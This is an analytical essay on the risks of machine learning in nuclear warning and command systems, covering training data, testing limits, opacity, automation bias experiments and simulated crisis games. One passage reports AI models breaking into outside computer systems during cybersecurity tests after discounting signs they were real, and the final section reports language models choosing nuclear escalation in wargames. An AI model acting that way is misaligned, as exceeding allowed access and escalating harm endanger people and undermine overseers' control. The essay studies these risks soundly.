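No satellite or radar has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a machine-learning program would have to learn what one looks like from test launches, exercises and simulations. The technical case against machine learning in nuclear warning starts from this lack of data. Alice Saltini, a researcher who advises governments on AI and nuclear risk, is one of its main proponents. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she argues that deep-learning models are unfit for nuclear use because they are unreliable, opaque, exposed to cyberattack and hard to align with human values. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple calculations.

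These objections mostly concern systems that states might build in the future. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning still relies on rules-based software. But they also cite Pathfinder as an example of machine learning. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for NORAD, so machine learning may already shape some of what warning officers see.

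### Training without an attack

Recordings of test launches can teach a program to recognise a single missile in flight, because a missile's exhaust gives off much the same heat whether or not the missile carries a warhead. But an attack could differ from a test in almost every other way. Many missiles might launch at once, from silos and submarines instead of test ranges, while the enemy jammed some sensors and destroyed others.

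Developers would have to fill the gap with synthetic data, which is generated by computer. Saltini's earlier study, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, questions whether such data would be reliable enough. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that programs trained to find objects in synthetic images often perform much worse on real ones, which differ in the look of the objects, the background clutter and the characteristics of the sensor. A simulated missile track might likewise lack the noise of an ageing satellite, so the program would never learn to ignore that noise. Developers can add real recordings, but only of events that have happened.

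### Distribution shift

A model can pass every test and then fail because conditions have changed and no longer match the data it learned from. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

Suppose a state tests a classifier on two kinds of harmless event, ordinary clutter and glare from low sunlight on clouds. The classifier handles clutter very well but glare badly.

| Harmless event | Chance of a false alarm | Share of events in the test | Share after the change |
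|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clutter | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Glare off clouds | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| All events together | | About 1 in 9,000 | About 1 in 100 |

At 1,000 events a year, the system that passed the test would raise a false alarm about once in nine years. If the state then moved its satellites to an orbit where they detected glare much more often, the same system would raise about ten false alarms a year. The software and its error rate for each kind of event would be unchanged. Its overall score looked excellent only because glare was so rare in the test.

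Engineers could catch this weakness by scoring each kind of event separately, but only for the kinds included in the test. A war might well produce several kinds that were missing from it.

Saltini imagines such a failure in an article set in 2029, during a war over Taiwan. American warning depends on a deep-learning model that was trained on synthetic data and has detected every previous test launch. The model reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles, an operator has no time for a second check, and the United States launches a counterattack against missiles that do not exist. Some people later blame an unusual combination of a routine submarine drill and strange weather, but nobody can be sure. The story assumes away the radar confirmation that American officers would normally look for, so it illustrates how a model might fail better than it illustrates how a war would start.

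Weather forecasting offers some of the best recent evidence on how learned models perform on events outside their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with a conventional model that calculates the physics of the atmosphere. The conventional model was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict too few records and to make them too mild, as if biased towards the weather in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a similar result, in which a model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms.

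Results from newer models weaken this evidence. The earlier comparisons used AI models that give a single forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that models giving a range of outcomes with probabilities clearly beat a leading physics-based system on extreme heat, including record heat, in every region and at every forecasting range studied. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI model predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than the same physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds.

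Learned models therefore do not always do worse on record-breaking events, but how far this helps in nuclear warning depends on the task. A record heatwave follows the same physics as the many lesser heatwaves in the training data. Recognising a missile's exhaust is a similar problem, because test launches provide closely similar examples. Recognising an attack is different, because an attack is a human decision with no smaller versions on record, and the attacker may choose its form to surprise the defender.

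### What testing can show

The rule that n trials without an error put the error rate below about 3/n comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system errs with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

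Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true error rate were higher than this, the chance of a record with no errors would have been less than 5 per cent.

After 300 trials without an error, a system's error rate could still be as high as one in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without an error, or about 4.7 million if one error occurred.

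Independent trials are hard to obtain. A satellite that takes 1,000 images of each of 3,000 events produces 3 million images, but the effective number of trials is closer to 3,000, because the program will tend to misread either all or none of the images taken of the same cloud a few seconds apart. That number of trials supports an upper limit on the error rate of only one in 1,000.

A computer could simulate 3 million events much faster than they would occur in the real world. But a test with no errors would put an upper bound on the error rate only for simulated events, and the gap between simulated and real data would remain unmeasured. Testing must also start over whenever developers retrain the model, since the new version may fail on events that the old one handled correctly.

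Missed attacks and false alarms need separate tests. The model in Saltini's story had detected every test launch. Even 300 such detections would show only that it misses fewer than about one test missile in 100. They would not measure its false alarm rate, because every launch was a real missile.

A language model in a command post would also have to tell an exercise from a real crisis. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported in September 2026 that models which broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests had discounted signs that those systems were real.

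The officials who approve such software may not know what evidence to ask for. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that policymakers who took part in a project with engineers and academics knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it.

The 3/n rule also applies to rules-based software and to people, and no existing warning system is likely to have met the one-in-a-million standard in service. But engineers have a second kind of evidence about rules-based software, because they can read the rules.

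### Opacity and confident mistakes

When a rules-based program reports a missile, an engineer can trace which conditions the signal met. A neural network's answer comes from a very large number of values that training has adjusted together, and few of them mean anything on their own. The largest language models have up to trillions of these values. A missile classifier could have far fewer and still have much too many for anyone to read.

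Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have favoured transparent and predictable software. They describe deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, as particularly suitable. A neural network can also be deterministic, once its developers stop training it and remove any random choices. But it is still harder to predict, because nobody can work out from its internal values how it will respond to a new input without running it.

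The confidence score that often comes with an answer can mislead as well. Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a program can answer only "missile", "aircraft" or "debris", and gives an unfamiliar reflection raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The usual formula divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials:

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.98

A warning program that must choose among three answers might label a reflection a missile with 98 per cent confidence. That figure means only that "missile" fits better than the other two answers, and the reflection may resemble nothing in the training data. Developers can add an "unknown" category or a separate check for unusual inputs, but they have to adjust either one using the unusual inputs they have thought of.

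Saltini calls confident answers of this sort hallucinations, a term more familiar from chatbots, and points out that a program could mistake odd atmospheric conditions for missiles, or missiles for a meteor. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also warns of both false positives and false negatives.

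A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 90 per cent probability happen about 90 per cent of the time. The evidence from weather forecasting is mixed. Wessel and colleagues found the AI models better calibrated than the physics-based system for extreme heat, but Chalumeau and colleagues found persistent calibration errors for cyclones. Forecasters can measure and correct such errors by comparing many forecasts with what happened, but nobody can do this for a program's estimate that a nuclear attack is 90 per cent likely.

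Rules-based systems also make confident mistakes, as the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 showed. Large ones are not always transparent either. NORAD's staff, for example, could never reproduce the failure of November 1979. Rules-based systems differ more clearly from neural networks in how they are repaired. In 1980, engineers traced the fault to one chip, and a programmer can often correct a bad rule without changing the others. Engineers usually fix a neural network by retraining it on more examples, which changes values throughout the program and may introduce new errors elsewhere.

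Opacity also affects the officer on duty. According to Messmer, Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. An officer whose software had a flawless record would have less reason for doubt, and Messmer fears the consequences of a false positive that nobody can explain. But an officer with minutes to decide could not read a rules-based program either. Direct access to the sensor data, which officers used to dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980, would help more than an explanation of the software.

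There has been some progress on explaining neural networks. In her earlier study, Saltini wrote that research on interpreting deep-learning models had not achieved much. By 2025 she accepted that techniques existed to make a model's reasoning visible, but said that they reduced its performance. For nuclear warning, a government might reasonably choose a slightly less accurate program that its engineers can examine. In the earlier study, Saltini also expected opacity to do little harm in software that routes messages, and much more in software that informs a decision to launch.

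### Deception and intrusion

An enemy can try to cause any of these errors deliberately, by feeding the sensors misleading signals or by breaking into the network and tampering with its data. Both dangers are older than machine learning, but machine learning adds another target, the training data. A trained model may also respond to details that a person would never notice.

Saltini considers existing defences against such attacks inadequate. Mishra and Reiner wrote in September 2025 that making AI reliably resistant to an adversary was still a difficult technical problem, though they expected progress over the next four to five years. Wehsener and colleagues add that replacing old analogue equipment will inevitably introduce new vulnerabilities, whatever kind of software the new equipment runs. They think it wise to assume intruders will get in.

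A nuclear rival has little reason to fake an attack by its own forces, since the victim might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack, or to make the victim's leaders distrust a true warning. Wehsener and colleagues write that leaders who know someone may have tampered with their data may be unable to decide anything. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would have a stronger motive to create a false alarm, and Saltini includes non-state groups among the possible attackers.

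Deception can also occur outside NC3. The Arms Control Association warns that AI in ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and information networks could give leaders false confidence in what they are told about a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) interviewed 32 experts after its science advisers raised a similar concern. The advisers thought that a human in the loop might be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can make the information people rely on less reliable.

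Independent checks offer some protection against intruders, as they do against ordinary faults. Participants in the workshops behind Saltini's earlier study wanted separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data sources. An intruder would then have to deceive several systems consistently and at the same time.

### How players reacted to vulnerable command systems

Whether a digital weakness leads to war also depends on what leaders do when they learn of it. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this using wargames held between 2018 and 2020. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part at universities, military colleges and a nuclear laboratory, and online. About 71 per cent were American, and just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

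Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour incited an uprising in a border region and declared its own rule there. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario and did not play against a live opponent.

Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team one of four combinations of cyber strength and weakness. Some teams had an exploit, a way to break into the rival's NC3 and prevent a launch. Some learned that the rival could do the same to them. Others had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither. The attack was deliberately a worst case. Teams read that it had a high probability of success, although a real command system would seldom be centralised enough for one attack to disable it.

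| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams that could disable the rival's command system used them. The percentages correspond to about eight of the 97 teams, which is a small number. But if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had it would be less than 1 in 200.

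Players seem to have been overconfident about the exploit. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the rival's. In the second scenario, more than 80 per cent of the teams with an exploit used it, often in plans that also used other means to destroy the rival's nuclear forces. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without one still planned such an attack.

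Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. These answers count against the common fear that a state with an insecure command system will fire early to avoid losing the chance.

Some vulnerable teams planned to give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to a machine. One told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Schneider and colleagues say many teams did one or the other, but they give examples instead of a count. The response form had no box for either choice, so the evidence comes from what teams happened to write down. It shows that such responses are plausible, but it can't show how common they would be.

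The games did not involve machine learning or false warnings, and the imaginary attack prevented launches instead of causing them. Their results apply to AI only if AI makes command systems easier to break into, or makes a rival believe that they are. In that case, the experiment suggests that the rival's confidence that it can break in may be more dangerous than the owner's fear of a break-in. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more independent routes and fewer central hubs, partly because an attacker who is unsure of success is more likely to hold back.

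### The comparison with existing systems

Supporters of machine learning can accept most of these weaknesses and still reply that the current arrangements are also imperfect. Falcone (2019), a US Navy officer, argues in the thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* that a rules-based program cannot cope with conditions its designers did not foresee. A learning system might do better, and Falcone sees removing false signals from sensor data as one of its most natural uses. People also become tired and frightened, so a learned program only has to be better than the current arrangements.

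This is the right standard, but a test score alone cannot show that a program meets it. Suppose the existing system raises a false alarm on one event in 1,000. The new program's rate is one in 10,000 under familiar conditions but one in 100 after a distribution shift, much as in the earlier example. If a fraction s of events occur under shifted conditions, its average rate is

0.0001(1 − s) + 0.01s

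This is lower than the existing system's rate as long as s is below about 9 per cent. The new program could therefore be safer on average despite a serious weakness. But some false alarms are more dangerous than others. Unfamiliar conditions are most likely in a crisis or a war, when a false alarm is most likely to be believed. A program with a tenth of the existing system's false alarm rate in peacetime and ten times its rate in a crisis could produce fewer false alarms overall and still make nuclear war more likely.

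The existing system would also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions, so a fair trial would run it and the machine-learning software on the same events and count the errors of each. No such comparison appears to be public. Falcone explains machine learning with the example of a program that looks for cancer in medical images. Its developers can check its answers against known diagnoses. A trial in nuclear warning could check answers this way only for routine signals, but if the software made far fewer errors on those, that would be a good reason to use it to sort them.

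Human judgement is hard to explain too, and nobody has tested an officer on millions of events. But officers can draw on knowledge from outside the sensor data, as Petrov did in 1983. Their mistakes also tend to differ from a program's, so an officer and a program together may catch errors that either would miss alone. Whether they do in practice depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

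Much of the disagreement narrows when specific uses of the software are considered. Falcone wants commanders to adopt machine learning deliberately and with its limits in mind. Saltini proposes a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 functions, but she thinks AI can be useful in narrow tasks where other systems provide a backup and people oversee the results. A filter that helps officers sort routine signals could satisfy both of them. But a model that replaced the separate sensor readings with its own assessment of whether an attack had begun would have to be reliable in conditions for which it has no data.

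## Whether human operators would catch the errors

Human control over nuclear use helps against a false report of an attack only if someone realises that the report is false. All five official nuclear-weapon states have promised some form of human control, and the usual answer to worries about faulty warning software is that a person will always make the decision.

### Approval and real control

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "human in the loop", quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, covers weapons that require a person to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the action doesn't require their approval.

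According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, people in nuclear command and control have traditionally checked warning data and dealt with technical faults, as well as approving decisions. A government could automate all the checks and fault handling, leave only the final decision to a person, and still truthfully say that a human was in the loop. SIPRI finds little clarity about what states mean by the term.

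An officer needs other evidence and enough time to check a machine's report against it. It also helps if the officer knows how the software tends to fail and has superiors who won't punish doubt. The officers who dismissed the alarm of November 1979 had data directly from the sensors and a few minutes to look at them. An officer with only a confidence score and an "approve" button would have the same formal authority but little chance of finding the mistake.

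During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews supervised the Patriot, an air-defence system that can fire by itself or with a person's approval. It shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, a crew member had confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target. Army guidance favoured the automatic mode, and critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, wrote that in the hands of a badly trained crew, an automated system is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted by the news site Breaking Defense).

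In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military bought and built the software. He argues that Army users and contractors were too disconnected during development, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction. If he is right, more sceptical crews might have caught the error, but the software would still have malfunctioned.

Approval can also become a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Operators could resume the treatment by pressing P. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing it dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one restarted the machine several times while it was delivering overdoses. Nuclear warning officers face a similar problem,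 since none of the 1,622 missile display conferences of 1979 concerned an attack. Software that removed meaningless alerts would help, but it would also make the remaining ones more believable.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies, so an officer who accepts a report from a very good program isn't necessarily showing it. The bias can lead people to act on a wrong report, or to miss something because the machine raised no alert. According to training slides hosted by NASA, when automation unexpectedly fails, people may not notice because they have stopped monitoring a system that usually works, and they may not understand what has gone wrong.

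High accuracy can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is sound. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected the correct output, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say only that the crew did not seem to recognise it. The difference affects whether crews need clearer screens, to avoid misreading them when frightened, or a reason to trust the machine.

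Officers in a warning centre who distrust the software could ignore its warning of a real attack, or keep believing an alarm it had correctly identified as false. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects users of a new technology to trust it too much at first, then too little, and eventually about the right amount. He suggests, however, that slightly too little trust might be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

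### Three experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that might be wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

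On average, participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted them in about half the rounds, so they would have given way in nearly half of the disagreements. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more learn its limits. The drop among those with the most background is based on fairly few people, as three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale of AI background from 0 to 1.

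These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Some of that reliance is also not specific to machines. When participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, they followed the human analyst more often than the AI.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

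When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer less than half as often as the public did, an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time compared with 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in AI and attitudes to it. Without adjustment, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent.

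This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues accept. The cadets had volunteered in return for a small course credit, and they took the survey three years after the public did, by which time AI tools were much more familiar. The researchers argue that the delay matters little.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the tests are good. But no test of nuclear warning software can include a real attack, so officers might reasonably trust a description that overstated what the tests had shown.

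Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion to AI was more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. For the cadets, it comes from 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

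A third experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, came much closer to Stanislav Petrov's situation in 1983. Its 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

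One group had no AI. A second group also saw assessments from what they believed was a specially trained language model, which was right in the first four crises. A third group saw the same kind of assessments, but the AI gave a clearly unreasonable warning in one of the first four crises. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

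Of the participants whose AI had always been right, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 launched. With groups this small, the true difference between the first two could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so it does not rule out that a confident human analyst would have misled people just as often.

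| Experiment | Participants | Task | Main result | Main difference from a warning centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, general public | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds | Changed answer after AI advice 16 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on AI background | No military training and nothing at stake |
| Aircraft, cadets | 236 cadets and 702 young members of the public | Same task, easier rounds | Followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent | Future army officers, not missile-warning crews |
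| Nuclear crisis | 113 people, mostly without relevant expertise | Decide on a first strike in 105 seconds | 31.4 per cent launched with a trusted AI, against 8.8 per cent without AI | One person judged the warning and decided to launch |

The crisis experiment has the most realistic subject, but its participants are the least like real warning officers. Those officers work in crews at several command posts that can compare what they see, and nobody at a warning centre can order a strike. This should make errors easier to catch than in a survey.

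But participants had seen the software succeed only four times, whereas an officer might have watched it work for years. They could also read every indicator the AI had used, while a real program might combine thousands. Stress could make officers either more careful or more willing to defer to the machine.

### When a better system is more dangerous

Let F be the number of false alarms a year, and p the chance that people launch in response to any one of them. When the risk is small, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is about

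F × p

Better software should reduce F, but people may trust its alarms more, which increases p. The table uses invented numbers.

| System | False alarms a year | Chance that people act on one | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Tenfold better, trust rises threefold | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Tenfold better, trust rises tenfold | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
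| Tenfold better, trust rises twentyfold | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

If false alarms become ten times rarer, the risk falls as long as p rises less than tenfold.

A fairly ordinary change in behaviour could cause a twentyfold rise in p. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, recommend analysing such risks with event trees, a method from nuclear power safety. Analysts list the safeguards that could stop an error and multiply together their chances of failing. Suppose a warning crew misses one false alarm in 100, and leaders launch in response to one in 100 of those that reach them. Multiplying the two gives 0.0001, the value of p for the existing system. If the crew trusted the new software so much that they missed 20 false alarms in 100, p would rise to 0.002, even though they would still catch most false alarms and the leaders' behaviour would not change.

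The crisis experiment gives some support to defenders of AI. The trusted AI made participants about 3.6 times as likely to launch. If the same increase applied to p, a tenfold better system would still cut the yearly risk by nearly two-thirds. However, the experiment could not have detected a twentyfold increase, because 8.8 per cent of participants launched without AI. Even if everyone with AI had launched, the rate would have risen only about elevenfold. Real crews and leaders presumably start from a much lower rate, which leaves more room for it to rise.

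The benefit could also be small even if nobody trusts the machine more. Software will probably remove the least convincing false alarms first, and people would have dismissed most of those anyway. Suppose there are ten false alarms in a decade. Nine are obvious mistakes, each with a 0.00001 chance of causing a launch, and one is convincing, with a 0.00091 chance. The total risk is about 0.001 a decade. Removing the nine obvious mistakes would cut false alarms by 90 per cent but the risk of a launch by only 9 per cent.

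Nobody can directly measure the chance that a false alarm would lead to a launch, because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles in response to one. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980 all ended without a launch. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, this means the chance of launching was probably below about 53 per cent each time, but four cases are too few to tell whether it was nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, add that there is little public information even about how often American and Soviet officers held such conferences.

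The value of p also varies from day to day. IEET, an American think tank, explains in a summary of the same researchers' model that leaders are more likely to mistake an event for an attack when tensions between the United States and Russia are high. Cutting only peacetime alarms would therefore reduce F much more than it would reduce the risk.

### False confidence among leaders

The event tree assumes that people know which machine they are relying on. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, doubts they will. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he counts automated launch among the gravest risks but considers it well understood. He warns of subtler risks from AI spread across many systems that feed into a nuclear decision, including some that nobody regards as part of NC3. For example, image-recognition software might pick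 out vehicles in satellite pictures, and a language model might help staff analyse a mission.

Results from AI systems could pass into broader assessments, sometimes with no mention of AI. Errors could spread from one system to the next, and people under pressure might accept them at each stage without checking. The assessments might look like reliable human intelligence by the time they reached a president. Shanahan writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped them.

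An example with invented figures shows how this could create false confidence. A leader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a rival is preparing an attack. Three reports then arrive, each ten times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the chance of an attack rises to about 50 per cent. But if all three come from one program's analysis of one satellite image, they count as a single report, and the chance is only about 1 per cent. A leader who did not know about the shared source would badly overestimate the danger, even if everyone in the chain had passed on the information accurately.

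Shanahan is warning about what could happen and gives no case in which it has. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal nuclear decision-making, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. He also accepts that some of the effects may differ little from what happened before AI. Human analysts have always summarised one another's work and sometimes dropped the sources. AI could make the problem worse by producing many more assessments, much faster, from a few widely used models.

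His argument applies even to states that keep machine learning out of their warning systems, as long as their analysts use it elsewhere.

### Training and design

In response to fears of automation bias, Horowitz argues that militaries want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and so have a strong incentive to train warning officers to avoid this bias. Kahn and colleagues' findings on cadets suggest that such training could work, and participants in the crisis experiment who had seen the AI fail were no more likely to launch than those who had no AI. If seeing one failure can have that effect, militaries could cheaply add simulated failures to officers' training.

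The crisis experiment did not test whether participants who had seen the AI fail would still believe a correct warning. They may have learned to judge its advice more carefully, or they may have started ignoring it. Preventing a mistaken launch is more important than getting full value from the software, so some extra doubt may be worthwhile, but officers who ignored the software altogether would lose its benefits.

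Better displays might make it easier to check the software's assessment. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot shut off and its pilots failed to recognise that the plane had stalled. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that a flurry of alerts had made the situation very hard to understand. If designers show warning officers the separate sensor readings as well as the software's assessment, they would therefore have to keep the display simple. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs prompt people to check an answer for themselves, and that simplistic explanations can make misplaced trust more likely.

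Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) recommend combining training and user-centred design with clearly assigned responsibility. An officer is more likely to challenge the machine if doing so is an explicit part of the job. The Patriot crews' orders and drills discouraged this, so reminding them individually to be sceptical would probably have achieved little.

These remedies address the argument about automation bias better than Shanahan's, because officers can't correct for software they don't know is there. He therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and governments to study how AI in neighbouring systems could influence a nuclear decision. It is also much easier to train warning crews than presidents, who do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises.

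Militaries could plant errors to test whether the remedies work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform when the AI helping them performs well, moderately well or badly. The method's developers found that experts often struggled to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes, and that AI made people either slightly better or much worse at their work.

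A similar test could insert false attacks into warning exercises and compare crews with and without the new software. By the 3/n rule, a crew would have to catch about 300 planted false alarms in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 100. That is feasible over several years of exercises, if the alarms vary enough to count as separate trials. However, crews would know they were in an exercise, where neither believing a false alarm nor doubting a real one would do any harm.

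## AI advice, speed and misjudging a rival

A leader can start a nuclear war by mistake even if every sensor works and every officer reads the screens correctly, because the leader may misunderstand why a rival is acting. Suppose satellites correctly show a rival's missile launchers leaving their bases. The rival may be getting ready to fire them or hiding them because it fears an attack, and a second sensor would only confirm that they had moved.

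AI could make such misreadings more likely by giving leaders advice that favours escalation, by leaving them less time to think, or by making them afraid of what a rival's AI might do or find.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence about AI advice comes from experiments in which language models run imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. One began with an invasion,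 one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis.

In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of their actions. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation in the scenario without a crisis. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time, but it does not represent the models people ordinarily use.

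The country descriptions encouraged some of this behavior. One country, for example, wanted to regain its historic territory "by all available means". When Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. The researchers call their results a proof of concept and warn against extrapolating from them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

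In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached a limited nuclear strike or a higher option. This is a share of games, not of decisions, though AI Frontiers reports it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. Two of the options above a limited strike are only threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less but the game's random accidents escalated it. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

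The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The score did not count deaths. The most serious nuclear threats earned less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A human adviser who believed that briefing might well recommend a strike too.

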